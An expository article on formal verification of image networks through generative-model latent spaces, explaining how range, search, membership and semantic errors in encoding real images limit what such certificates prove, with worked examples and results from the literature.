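# Encoder and inversion error when latent-space certificates are applied to real images

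## What a latent-space certificate proves, and for which images

A latent-space certificate is a mathematical proof, obtained by neural network verification, that a network gives acceptable outputs on every image that a generative model produces from a stated set of inputs. Researchers have built such proofs for several kinds of network, including ones that recognise faces, estimate a car's distance from a lane marking or steer an aircraft along a runway.

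### Neural network verification

A verification problem consists of a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of allowed outputs. Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, ask whether f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. X normally contains infinitely many inputs, so testing them one by one cannot prove that the property holds. A verifier instead encloses X in a simple shape such as a box and computes, layer by layer, a shape that contains everything the layer could output. If the last shape lies inside Y, the property holds for every input in X. The shapes may also contain values that the network never produces, so the last one can extend outside Y even when the property holds. If the last shape extends outside Y, the verifier splits X into smaller pieces or tightens the shapes, then tries again. A run ends with a proof, a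 counterexample (an input in X whose output falls outside Y) or, if time or memory runs out, no answer.

These tools are now general-purpose software, but the user still has to choose X. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round of an annual contest in which the organisers run every tool on standard hardware and use standard file formats for networks and properties. The 2025 round had eight teams, 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

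Most work on image networks has taken X to be a ball around one picture, meaning all images whose pixels each differ from the original by at most a small amount ε. Such a ball is a reasonable model of sensor noise or deliberate tampering but a poor model of a change in pose. Suppose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and a picture shows a sharp black-and-white edge. If the camera turns slightly and the edge moves over by one pixel, the pixels along it change from 0 to 1. A ball that contains the new picture must let every pixel change by up to 1, so it contains every possible image.

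Simple formulas do describe some larger changes. A rotation of the picture in its own plane has one parameter, the angle, so a user can put a layer that performs the rotation in front of the network and verify over a range of angles. Hanspal and Lomuscio list smooth changes of illumination among the cases this technique handles. No comparable formula exists for a head that turns in three dimensions, or for snow that settles on a street sign, the example in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022). For a network that steers an aircraft from a wing camera, a user would have to specify which points in pixel space look like a runway.

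### Generators

A generative model can get around this by learning a description of such images from examples. Verification uses the model's generator G, a network that turns a short vector of numbers, the latent code z, into an image G(z). Moving z slightly usually changes the image gradually, and in a well-trained model some of these changes correspond to things a person would name, such as the angle of a face.

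A common way to obtain a generator is to train a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks are trained against each other. The generator G turns a random code z into an image, and the discriminator D outputs the probability that an image came from the training data. Training adjusts D to increase log D(x) on real images x and log(1 − D(G(z))) on generated ones, and adjusts G to decrease the second quantity. Generating images afterwards requires only G. In a conditional GAN, both networks also receive a label, such as the camera position, so a user can request an image for a given position. A GAN in this basic form maps only from code to image.

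A variational autoencoder (VAE) also contains an encoder E, which maps images to codes. For an image x, the encoder outputs a mean μ(x) and a spread σ(x) for each coordinate of the code. During training, the model samples a code from the normal distribution with that mean and spread, and the generator, here called the decoder, turns the code back into an image. The training loss penalises the difference between x and its reconstruction, and also the distance between the encoder's distribution and a fixed prior, usually the standard normal distribution. The second penalty pulls the codes of all training images into one neighbourhood around zero. This helps verification because points between two codes tend to decode to plausible images, and a region of moderate size contains most of the codes that matter. After training, a user can skip the sampling and take μ(x) as the code E(x).

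### The certificate

The output of G has the same format as the input of f, so a user can connect the two and treat them as one network that computes f(G(z)). This network has one input for each coordinate of the code z. *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems* (Serrano, Sylla and Warren, 2020) does this for a network that estimates a vehicle's distance from a lane marking. That network reads images of 16 by 16 pixels, so it has 256 inputs. With a decoder in front, the joined network has two inputs, the vehicle's distance d and yaw angle θ. Having fewer inputs helps because verifiers often have to divide the input set into cells, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

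If Zc denotes the set of codes that a proof covers, the certified region, then the certificate has this form:

for all z in Zc, f(G(z)) is in Y.

For a classifier, Y is the set of outputs where the correct class has the highest score. In the lane-marking case, the allowed outputs depend on the input because the estimate must lie within 0.25 of the true distance d, so |f(G(d, θ)) − d| < 0.25. Serrano and colleagues divided the range of distances and angles into a 20 by 20 grid and ran the verifier separately on each of the 400 cells, producing a map of which cells were proved, refuted or undecided.

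A counterexample from such a run is a code, which G turns into a picture that a person can inspect. Wu and colleagues say this partly remedies the method's dependence on the generator. If the picture looks realistic, f is at fault, but if it looks wrong, the generator needs more training in that area.

Working in latent space reduces the number of inputs, but the verifier must then analyze the layers of G as well as those of f. Image generators also often end in an S-shaped function such as the sigmoid, while many verifiers are designed for piecewise-linear functions. Wu and colleagues addressed this by starting with loose bounds on the sigmoid and tightening them only around the false counterexamples those bounds allow.

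### Shapes of the certified region

Zc determines what the certificate covers, and the literature uses a few shapes for it. The simplest is a line segment. A user encodes two real images that differ in the respect of interest, such as two views of the same object, and lets Zc be all points E(x1) + α(E(x2) − E(x1)) with α between 0 and 1. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) describes the segment by its direction. A change such as a new hair colour corresponds to a direction in latent space, and the certificate covers a segment along that direction.

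Defining a ball or box around a single code takes only one image. Hanspal and Lomuscio include every code whose coordinates each differ from those of E(x) by less than ε, assuming that nearby codes decode to commonly seen variations. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) defines a more elaborate region with a conditional VAE trained on pairs of an image and its altered copy. The generator receives the original image x along with the code, and the region consists of the codes μ(x) + σ(x)·u for all vectors u of length at most a chosen radius. Wu and colleagues verified classifiers for handwritten digits and small colour photographs on regions of this type, with blur, contrast and fog among the changes. Because σ(x) scales the region, the same radius gives regions of different sizes for different images, so two certified radii are not directly comparable.

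When a single coordinate of the code controls a single attribute, Zc can be an interval along that coordinate, with the others fixed at the values the encoder gave. Generators do not have this property by default, and developers usually have to train for it with labelled data. *Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (2021) gives the example of a coordinate for the angle of a face. The encoder extracts the angle from a photograph, and the generator renders the same face turned by any number of degrees. Hanspal and Lomuscio point out that an interval of this kind can cover poses in which the dataset never shows the object.

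All of these regions start from the code of a particular photograph, so the encoder determines where they lie. For vehicles and aircraft, researchers mostly use a generator conditioned on the physical state, and the engineer writes the region down directly as a box of states. Cai, Fan and Bak (2025) explain in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems* that they use a generator because nobody knows how to model mathematically which images are possible from a given state. Because the state alone does not determine the image, the box also includes a few latent variables for whatever else varies. In a second experiment, Serrano and colleagues used such latents to represent a gap of random width in the lane marking. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, used two latents alongside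 the position and heading of a taxiing aircraft.

A range of GAN noise values is much harder to interpret than a range of positions. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, object that a box of noise values corresponds to no clear range of conditions. They train a generator on simulated images paired with the conditions used to render them, so that each latent is a physical quantity with a known interval and Zc is a box of physical conditions.

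### GenProve: a segment between two encodings

GenProve is a verifier for segments. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) introduced it as ApproxLine, and *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021) uses its present name. The 2020 experiments use CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits labelled for 40 attributes such as "bald" and "young". The network f is an attribute detector with one output per attribute, and a positive output means the attribute is present.

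The main example checks whether the detector's answers stay the same while a head turns. Mirman and colleagues take one portrait, flip it left to right, and encode both versions as e1 and e2. Points on the segment between e1 and e2 decode to synthetic pictures of the head at intermediate angles. The property for attribute i is that output i of f(G(z)) keeps the sign it has at e1 for every z on the segment. None of the 40 attributes concerns pose, so the property should ideally hold for all of them.

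Ordinary verifiers do badly on this problem because they mostly enclose sets in convex shapes, and a convex shape that contains two images must also contain their pixel-by-pixel average. For a portrait and its mirror image, the average is a blend of two faces that look in opposite directions. A verifier that has to allow for such pictures can seldom prove anything. When Mirman and colleagues tried two precise convex methods on a similar task with handwritten digits, neither proved anything.

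GenProve follows the curved path of images instead. A linear layer maps a straight segment to a straight segment. A ReLU layer, which replaces negative numbers with zero, bends the segment wherever one of its coordinates crosses zero. The segment becomes a chain of shorter and shorter pieces as it passes through the network. Tracking every piece would give an exact answer, but the exact method often ran out of graphics memory on the decoder, which has about 74,000 neurons, and the detector, which has about 25,000. GenProve therefore replaces groups of short neighbouring pieces with a box that contains them and keeps the remaining pieces exact, which loses some precision but preserves soundness.

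In the deterministic form of the result, if every final piece and every final box lies on the correct side of zero, the detector gives the same answer for every code on the segment between e1 and e2. For the turning head, Mirman and colleagues proved this for 32 of the 40 attributes in the worst case.

The probabilistic form is for attributes that fail somewhere on the segment. Each piece has a weight equal to the fraction of the original segment it represents, and a box has the total weight of the pieces it replaced. The lower bound is the total weight of the pieces and boxes that lie wholly on the correct side, and the upper bound also includes those that lie only partly on it. In an example from the 2020 paper, a box of weight 0.6 lies wholly on the correct side and the remaining segment, of weight 0.4, contains a violation, so the analysis certifies a probability of at least 0.6. Splitting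 the remaining segment at the point where the answer changes would make the bound exact.

In a second test, the segment starts at the code of one portrait and runs in the direction that adds a moustache, computed from about 80,000 training images. Along this segment, 30 of the 40 attributes were provably constant. The attribute "no beard" was not, and GenProve showed that it held on a fraction of the segment between 0.83522 and 0.83528. These bounds are certain, whereas an estimate from random samples comes with a confidence level. Over 100 pairs of portraits, the average gap between the two bounds was below 0.002 and the computation took under 30 seconds, while sampling often hit the 60-second limit.

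The probability in a probabilistic certificate is over codes drawn uniformly from the latent-space segment, so 0.835 is a fraction of the segment's length. It doesn't estimate how often the detector is right about people with moustaches, because equal lengths of the segment need not correspond to equal numbers of photographs.

### Generated images and camera images

The certificate covers generated images G(z), but the deployed network receives a camera image x. In the head-turning test, the certified path begins at G(E(x)), the autoencoder's reconstruction of the portrait, and Mirman and colleagues show the portrait and its reconstruction side by side as two different pictures. The proof therefore might not cover the original portrait. Serrano and colleagues acknowledge this restriction by describing their guarantee as correctness "modulo the learned decoder", and Katz and colleagues limit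 theirs to images that their generator can produce.

The certificate applies directly to a camera image x if some code z in Zc satisfies G(z) = x exactly, because f(x) then equals f(G(z)) and lies in Y. Even a small photograph has thousands of pixel values, and a generator with a few dozen inputs can almost never match all of them. Without an exact match, the certificate alone does not show whether f(x) lies in Y.

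## Four ways the link from proof to real image can break

When no code reproduces a camera image exactly, an engineer can still look for a code that comes close. This is inversion, and *GAN Inversion* (2021), a survey, describes its goal as an image that the generator can synthesise entirely and that stays close to the real one. Inversion returns a code ẑ. If ẑ lies in the certified region Zc, the network f gives an allowed output on the reconstruction G(ẑ). Four kinds of error can stop this result from carrying over to the real image x:

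- Range error is the distance from x to the closest image the generator can produce, which is the minimum of ‖x − G(z)‖ over all allowed codes z.
- Search error is the extra distance that arises when inversion misses the best code. It equals ‖x − G(ẑ)‖ minus the range error.
- Membership error is a wrong verdict on whether the best code of x lies in Zc.
- Semantic mismatch is a reconstruction that lies close to x but has lost or changed an attribute that matters for the task.

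The distance ‖·‖ is the square root of the summed squared pixel differences.

### An example with two pixels

Suppose an image has two pixels, x = (x1, x2), and the generator is G(z) = (z, 0) for codes z between −1 and 1, so the second pixel of a generated image is always zero. The network computes the score f(x) = 1 + 0.5·x1 − 4·x2, and a positive score is the correct answer. On a generated image the score is 1 + 0.5z, which has a minimum of 0.5 at z = −1. The certificate "f(G(z)) is positive for every z in [−1, 1]" is therefore true.

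Now the camera records x = (0.2, 0.3). Its distance to G(z) is √((z − 0.2)² + 0.3²), which is smallest at z = 0.2, so the best code is 0.2 and the range error is 0.3. The reconstruction (0.2, 0) scores 1.1, but the real image scores 1 + 0.1 − 1.2 = −0.1, so the network misclassifies it. The certificate is still true, but it covers a line in the plane of possible images, and x lies off that line.

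Suppose next that the engineer uses an encoder that returns 0.5 instead of 0.2. The reconstruction is then (0.5, 0), at a distance of √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.424 from x. Of this, 0.3 is range error and the remaining 0.124 is search error.

In practice the engineer sees only the total reconstruction distance. The generator produces a second image, (0.5, 0), exactly from the code 0.5. If the encoder returns 0.2 for it, the reconstruction distance is 0.3, the same as for the first image with its best code. A better search would reduce the second image's distance to zero but leave the first's unchanged.

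### Separating range error from search error

In *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017) faced the same problem in compressed sensing, which reconstructs a signal from fewer measurements than the signal has entries. They searched for the reconstruction among a generator's outputs and identified three sources of error: representation error, which is the same as range error; optimization error, which corresponds to search error; and measurement error, which disappears when the whole image is available.

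To test the search alone, Bora and colleagues generated an image from a random code and treated it as if it were real, so its range error was zero. Gradient descent recovered such images almost perfectly. They then ran the same search on real test images, with every pixel available. The average squared error per pixel was 0.005 for handwritten digits and 0.020 for celebrity portraits, whose pixel values ran from −1 to 1. They attributed these errors to range error, assuming that the search works as well on real images as on generated ones. The experiment did not test that assumption. If the search works less well on real images, the figures overestimate range error, because a poor search can only add distance. *Generator Surgery for Compressed Sensing* (2021) also found that range error made up most of the total error, and reduced it by giving the generator extra degrees of freedom during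 the search.

Range error also depends on which codes the engineer allows. *One-bit Compressed Sensing using Generative Models* (2025) restricts codes to a ball of radius r and notes that a larger r expands the generator's range and so reduces representation error. The certificate must then hold on the added images too. In the two-pixel example, extending the codes from [−1, 1] to [−3, 3] brings the image (1.4, 0) into range, but G(−3) scores −0.5, so the certificate is false for the extended range. The image (0.2, 0.3) stays out of range because no code changes the second pixel.

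*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) measured this effect for image-based controllers. It compared a conditional GAN, which has latent variables besides the physical state, with a generator that has none. On a braking task, the GAN's two latent variables ranged only over [−0.08, 0.08], yet they changed background regions irrelevant to control. Across the benchmarks, the computed sets of states that the system might reach were 2.0 to 637 times larger with the GAN. The GAN also matched the real camera less closely than the other generator did, despite producing a wider set of images.

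### Membership error

Let the certified region be Zc = [−0.3, 0.3]. The first image, (0.2, 0.3), has its best code at 0.2, inside the region, but the encoder returned 0.5, so a check on the returned code wrongly places the image outside. The second image, (0.5, 0), has its best code at 0.5, outside the region, but the encoder returned 0.2, so the same check wrongly places it inside.

Wrongly judging an image to be outside the certified region leaves a possibly useful certificate unused, and the system may switch to a fallback unnecessarily. Wrongly judging it to be inside is more dangerous, because the user then relies on a proof that does not cover the image's best match. In this example the network is also right at 0.5, but a proof over [−0.3, 0.3] gives no reason to expect that.

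A small search error can still produce a wrong verdict, because the verdict depends on how far the code moves compared with its distance from the region's boundary. For the image (0.31, 0), an encoder that returns 0.29 is off by only 0.02, yet the check wrongly places the image inside the region. For the image (0, 0), an encoder that returns 0.25 makes a much larger error, but the verdict is still right.

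The membership check can fail even when the reconstruction is perfect. *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network* (2016) points out that one image may correspond to several codes, particularly if the generator has collapsed, a training failure in which many codes produce much the same picture. If the example's generator is replaced with G(z) = (|z|, 0) and Zc is [0, 0.3], the image (0.2, 0) has two exact codes, 0.2 and −0.2. If inversion returns −0.2, both range error and search error are zero, but the check places the image outside the certificate, which does cover it because G(0.2) is the same image. A correct check would test whether any of the best codes lies in Zc, and a search that returns a single code cannot determine that.

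*Invert and Defend* (2019) says that exact inversion is impossible because of this lack of a one-to-one correspondence. It adds that the search is hard because the distance is not convex in z, so an optimizer can get trapped in a poor solution. Some generators are invertible, however, and *When and How Can Deep Generative Models be Inverted?* (2020) derives conditions for invertibility that hold whatever inversion algorithm is used. An engineer who relies on a unique code has to show that the generator in use meets such conditions.

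### Semantic mismatch

Pixel distance gives every direction of change the same weight, but a network is more sensitive to some directions than others. In the two-pixel example, moving the first pixel by 0.3 changes the score by 0.15, while moving the second pixel, which the generator leaves out, by the same amount changes it by 1.2.

The information that inversion loses from photographs also follows a pattern. *High-Fidelity GAN Inversion for Image Attribute Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) examined encoders for face and car generators. Typical encoders reproduced the coarse layout but made images look more like most of the training data, such as an unobstructed face in a normal pose without shadows. They reproduced background, lighting, make-up and accessories least accurately. Earlier methods also failed on a face partly covered by a hand and on a car seen from an unusual angle.

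The average error can be small despite such losses. Suppose spectacle frames occupy 1% of a portrait and the reconstruction paints skin over them, putting each of those pixel values off by 1 on a scale from −1 to 1. These pixels add 0.01 to the average squared error, half of the 0.020 that Bora and colleagues measured on portraits. A network that checks whether a driver is wearing required glasses would give the wrong answer on the reconstruction, even though the average error would look ordinary. The correct answer can also change. If a decoder redraws the "3" on a speed-limit sign as an "8", few pixels differ, but the sign shows a different limit.

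*Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network (II)* (2018) notes that GANs are hard to train and that often the only available code captures some of a picture's features and misses others. It recommends inversion as a way to see which features a model has learned. An engineer can do the same before a verification run by reconstructing images that contain the attribute of interest and checking whether the attribute appears in the reconstructions.

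A certificate can mislead if the attribute being tested is lost in encoding or decoding. Hanspal and Lomuscio note that the encoder may give all variations of an attribute the same code, or the decoder may be unable to draw them. For example, a segment may run from the code of a bare face to the code of the same face with glasses. If the decoder never draws glasses, every picture along the segment shows nearly the same bare face, and the network's output hardly changes. The verifier then proves that the network is robust on this segment, and a reader may conclude that glasses do not affect the network, even though no image in the proof contains glasses.

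### Three uses of inversion

How much each error matters depends on what the engineer needs the code for.

At design time, inversion determines where the certified region lies, as it does for GenProve's segments. If the search returns the wrong code, the proof is still true but covers the wrong region. For example, if the encoder returns 0.5 for the image (0.2, 0.3) and the engineer certifies the codes within 0.1 of that value, the proof covers [0.4, 0.6] and misses the neighbourhood of the intended image. There is usually time to run a slow, careful search and to compare G(ẑ) with x by eye.

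A well-placed region can still miss the real variations the engineer meant it to cover. Hanspal and Lomuscio tested this for segments that represent a change of pose. They produced images at several stages of the change, joined the codes of the two extreme images with a segment, and measured how far the codes of the intermediate images lay from it. For most queries, the distances were low compared with those in an untrained latent space, and they fell further when training pushed the encoder and decoder to be inverses of each other. Even so, the code of a real intermediate image will almost never lie exactly on the segment, because a segment has no width.

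At run time, the system uses inversion to decide whether a new image x falls under an existing certificate, and an error in that decision has immediate consequences. Computing f(x) gives the network's answer but doesn't show whether it is correct. The engineer knows the correct answer for the certified region because they chose the region to contain, say, only stop signs. Matching x to the region therefore gives the system something to compare f(x) with.

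In the two-pixel example, the network f gives (0.2, 0.3) a score of −0.1, and the score alone doesn't show that this negative answer is wrong. If inversion returns the best code, 0.2, the image is matched to a region where the correct answer is positive, so the mistake can be detected. If the encoder returns 0.5, the check finds no region and the mistake goes undetected. If the match were fully reliable, the network would be unnecessary, because the region alone would give the answer. The proof shows that f gives that same answer on every generated image in the region, so when f(x) disagrees, the cause must be the difference between x and its reconstruction or a wrong match.

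*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) constructs regions that would suit such a check. It trains a VAE on front-camera images, links flat-sided regions of the latent space to control actions, and verifies the decoder and controller together on each region. It also assumes that the latent space preserves the mapping between images and actions. A run-time check would depend on this assumption, because an image encoded into the wrong region would be compared against the wrong action.

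If a certificate covers the entire latent domain and requires the same thing everywhere, as the one over [−1, 1] does, nobody has to compute a code for the image, only assume that a matching one exists. This removes search error and membership error, because there is no search and no boundary inside the domain. Range error and semantic mismatch remain, and the certificate still fails for (0.2, 0.3). Proofs about vehicles and aircraft often cover a box of physical states and similarly assume that the generator can produce whatever the camera would record in each state. To make that assumption plausible, the latents that represent everything other than the physical state have to span enough variation, which is what loosened the GAN results above.

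### Is the mapping from image to code straightforward?

Researchers disagree about how serious these problems are. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* presents GCert, a tool built by Yuan, Wang and Su to certify changes along latent directions. The paper defines such a change starting from an image x on the generator's manifold, the set of images it can produce, and the image's code z. A footnote calls the mapping from x to z "straightforward and well-studied", and GCert's algorithm simply sets z to G⁻¹(x), then uses G(z) in place of the original image.

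For an image on the manifold, this replacement changes nothing. GCert also addresses duplicate codes by training the generator so that, for some constant C, the distance between two generated images is between 1/C and C times the distance between their codes. The lower bound means that two different codes cannot give the same image. The researchers estimated C on 10,000 inputs per generator and found values between 2 and 5, which supports the property but does not prove it for every code. Neither bound applies to a photograph off the manifold.

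The footnote cites VAEs and Glow, a generative model with a built-in inverse, as well as a paper by Wang and colleagues. Glow's inverse is exact. A VAE's encoder gives every image a code, but the decoder is not guaranteed to return the same image. GCert's own experiments used GANs. Wang and colleagues wrote that reducing a real image to a low-dimensional code "would inevitably lead to information loss". To reduce that loss, they computed a map of the lost details and fed it to the generator alongside the code, so the improved reconstruction depends on more than the z that GCert varies.

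For some changes, such as adding rain or fog, GCert needs no code for the photograph because its generators take the photograph itself and the strength of the effect as inputs. Yuan, Wang and Su also exclude changes that the generator never saw in training, and suggest that users retrain it on the missing cases. This is a reasonable limit on the changes a certificate covers, but it does not help when the generator cannot reproduce the starting photograph.

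*Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* first explains its method with an encoder and a generator that exactly inverts it, then calls this a "less realistic assumption" and relaxes it.

Hanspal and Lomuscio object more fundamentally. Let X be the set of real images that the engineer wants to cover, and write E⁻¹(z) for an image whose code is z. They say that an encoding can fail in two ways:

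- It can be loose: z in Zc does not imply that E⁻¹(z) is in X.
- It can be incomplete: x in X does not imply that E(x) is in Zc.

An incomplete encoding leaves out images that the engineer meant to cover, and nothing in the proof shows this. A loose encoding makes the proof harder, because the verifier may have to cover irrelevant images and may fail on one of them. At run time, it also lets in images that don't belong. For the two-pixel generator, an encoder that always finds the best code returns x1 and ignores x2, so it gives (0.2, 0) and (0.2, 0.3) the same code, although the network is right about only one of them. A check based only on the code can't tell them apart, so it must also use the residual x − G(E(x)).

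The two papers use conflicting terms, so their disagreement is easy to miss. GCert's segment is "sound" if it misses no changed image and "complete" if it contains nothing else. An encoding that Hanspal and Lomuscio call incomplete would be unsound in GCert's terms, and one they call loose would be incomplete. Yuan, Wang and Su argue that GCert's segment is both sound and complete, but they define the changed images as outputs of G, so their argument covers only generated images. Hanspal and Lomuscio compare the region with the real images in X. They state that their own method, which verifies the network's internal features instead of decoded pictures, does not solve the problem of loose and incomplete encodings. The comparison with real images is the relevant one for a camera image, and GCert's argument does not settle it.

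## Learned encoders and how they fail

An encoder finds an image's latent code in a single pass through a network, which makes it the fastest form of inversion and the natural choice for a system that has to check images as they arrive. Its training largely determines which images it reconstructs poorly.

### How developers train encoders

An ordinary autoencoder learns E and G together by reducing ‖x − G(E(x))‖² on real images. This loss places no condition on the codes, so a point between two codes may decode to nonsense. With a standard normal prior, a VAE adds the penalty ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²) for each coordinate of the code. The penalty is zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and a coordinate with those values for every image carries no information. Training therefore stores a detail in the code only if doing so reduces the reconstruction error by more than it increases the penalty. Spectacles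 cover few pixels, so storing them reduces the error only slightly, and a VAE may leave them out.

Mirman and colleagues compared VAEs with CycleAE, which adapts CycleGAN, a system for translating between two kinds of image. CycleAE translates between photographs and latent codes instead. It is trained to reconstruct a photograph after encoding it. One discriminator pushes the codes towards a normal distribution, and another pushes the decoded images to look like real photographs.

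BiGAN and ALI, two versions of the same idea from 2016, train an encoder E alongside a GAN. The discriminator D receives either a real image with the encoder's code for it, (x, E(x)), or a generated image with the code that produced it, (G(z), z). Training adjusts D to increase log D(x, E(x)) + log(1 − D(G(z), z)) and adjusts E and the generator G to decrease it. If D can no longer distinguish the two kinds of pair, E inverts G. In practice, training stops short of that point, and no term in the loss compares x with its reconstruction G(E(x)), so the reconstruction of a dog photograph can show a different dog of the same breed.

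Other developers start from a finished GAN, leave its generator unchanged and train an encoder for it. The best-known of these encoders are for StyleGAN, a generator often used for faces. StyleGAN converts its random code into a "style vector" of 512 numbers and feeds that vector to every layer. The pSp encoder instead predicts a separate style vector for each layer. Its training loss adds up the pixel differences between photograph and reconstruction, the differences between the features a trained image network extracts from them, and, for faces, a measure of whether the two show the same person. The e4e encoder adds penalties that keep the vectors for different layers similar to one another and close to those StyleGAN would produce. ReStyle gives the encoder both the photograph and the current reconstruction, and corrects the code over several passes.

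### Why Buzhinsky and colleagues use autoencoders

Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2021), in *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models*, tested classifiers by changing latent codes and decoding the results. This required both generating new images and encoding real ones. A generative autoencoder does both, because its decoder also learns to turn random codes into realistic images. They note that an encoder can be added to a GAN later, but that good inversions take more effort, especially at high resolution.

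In their experiments, they trained autoencoders with codes of 511 numbers for celebrity portraits and photographs of scenes. For handwritten digits, they used GANs and found each code by gradient descent. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they had a GAN but no encoder, and gradient descent would have been too slow. So they measured robustness only around random codes, and the ImageNet results don't cover any real photographs.

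Buzhinsky and colleagues also measured how reconstruction affects classifier accuracy. Gender classifiers trained on portraits without special measures for robustness were right on 97.6% of the photographs and 98.4% of the reconstructions. The accuracy of scene classifiers trained the same way fell from 98.4% to 96.6%. The rise on portraits matters for proofs because a certificate may cover images that are easier to classify than the photographs they replace. One possible cause is that they trained a separate autoencoder for each class and encoded every test image with the one for its true class. An autoencoder trained only on women's faces may make an ambiguous woman's face more typical. A deployed system could not choose the autoencoder this way, because the true class would be unknown.

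A classifier can also have similar accuracy on photographs and their reconstructions while giving different answers for some pairs. If it misclassifies 20 photographs and the reconstructions of 20 others, its accuracy is the same on both sets, but its answers differ for 40 pairs.

### How large the reconstruction errors are

Buzhinsky and colleagues report the root-mean-square difference per pixel value between images and their reconstructions. It was 0.175 for portraits of women, 0.205 for portraits of men, 0.217 for bedrooms and 0.234 for church exteriors.

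Hanspal and Lomuscio also report how much harder verification becomes as reconstruction improves. They trained three autoencoders on celebrity portraits of 64 by 64 pixels, each with a 32-number code and a decoder of a different size. They used a verifier to check whether a gender classifier gives the same answer along the whole segment between the codes of a portrait and its mirror image. The table shows the results for 100 queries. Pixel values run from −1 to 1. FID, the Fréchet Inception distance, measures how much the decoded images as a group differ from the real ones in the features of a trained image network, and lower is better.

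| Decoder | Error per pixel | FID | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 0.064 | 219 | 61 | 39 | 0 |
| Deep | 0.053 | 107 | 64 | 29 | 7 |
| ResNet18 | 0.051 | 90 | 0 | 42 | 58 |

The largest decoder had the lowest error and produced the most realistic images, but the verifier proved nothing with it. The verifier had to analyse about 200,000 activations in the combined decoder and classifier, compared with 5,000 when using the smallest decoder. An engineer who needs a proof would therefore have to use a less accurate decoder. The last two decoders also have nearly the same pixel error, although their FID scores differ noticeably.

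Longer codes also reduce the error. In Hanspal and Lomuscio's own method, which works on the classifier's internal features, the error on the same portraits fell from 0.058 with a code of 32 numbers to 0.031 with a code of 392. The comparison is imperfect because the longer codes also drew on earlier layers of the classifier, which retain more of the picture.

Both sets of figures are several years old, and image autoencoders have improved since. But much of the improvement depends on codes far too long for verifiers that divide the latent space into cells. The autoencoder in Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, encodes a 512 by 512 pixel colour image as 16,384 numbers. Its reconstructions look nearly identical to the originals, apart from details such as small text. Halving the range of each number once would produce 2^16,384 cells.

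### One network for all images

An encoder uses the same weights for every image, so it usually returns a slightly worse code than a separate search for each image would. Researchers call the average shortfall the amortization gap, because the encoder spreads, or amortizes, the work of finding codes over all images. They compute a VAE's gap from the full training loss, but for a certificate the relevant loss is the reconstruction distance, and the gap is then the encoder's average search error.

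A variant of the two-pixel example shows how the gap arises. Let the generator be G(z) = (z³, 0) and the encoder be E(x) = a·x1, with one adjustable weight a. The generator maps the code 1 to the image (1, 0) and the code 0.5 to (0.125, 0). Encoding the first image correctly requires a = 1, and encoding the second requires a = 4. With a = 1, the encoder gives (0.125, 0) the code 0.125, which decodes to about (0.002, 0). The generator can produce (0.125, 0) exactly, so the entire error of 0.123 comes from the encoder. If the certified region is [0.4, 0.6], the encoder also wrongly places the image outside it.

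A larger encoder, ReStyle's repeated passes, and a short optimization starting from the encoder's output each narrow the gap. The gap tends to be wider on new images because training reduced the loss only on the training images.

### Training on generated images

A GAN supplies unlimited training data for an encoder E, because a developer can draw a code z and generate the image G(z), so the correct output for each image is known exactly. The encoder is trained to recover z by minimizing ‖E(G(z)) − z‖². However, the training data never includes images outside the generator's range, such as real photographs.

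In the original two-pixel example, where the second pixel of every generated image is zero, the encoder E(x) = x1 + c·x2 has zero training loss for any value of c, so training on generated images gives no reason to prefer c = 0 over c = 1. With c = 1, the encoder gives the real image (0.2, 0.3) the code 0.5 instead of 0.2, which is the same faulty code as in the earlier discussion of search error. Training on real images with the reconstruction loss would favor c = 0, because the loss for a real image is (c·x2)² + x2², which is smallest at c = 0.

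Buzhinsky and colleagues found that it takes a smaller change to alter a classifier's answer around random codes than around the codes of real images. They searched for the smallest such change, on a scale where a typical random code has length 1. For a gender classifier trained in the ordinary way, the average was 0.067 around random codes and 0.095 around the codes of real portraits. For scenes, the averages were 0.056 and 0.098. They attribute the difference to the lower quality of generated images, which makes the classifier less confident from the start. The search may miss smaller changes, so the averages are probably too high. Even so, a robustness result for random codes is a poor guide to robustness around encoded photographs.

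### Shared codes, unfamiliar images and sensitive encoders

A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, and any continuous encoder that maps all such pictures to 32 numbers must give some different pictures the same code. This is harmless if the pictures differ only in sensor noise, but dangerous if they have different correct answers.

An encoder also returns a code for images unlike anything in its training data. For example, a face encoder given a photograph of a lorry returns the code of a face. In a VAE, the penalty term pulls the codes of all training images towards zero, and nothing prevents the code of an unfamiliar image from landing among them. If that happens, a check on the code alone would place the lorry inside a region certified for faces. The residual would reveal the mismatch, provided that the decoder cannot generate lorries.

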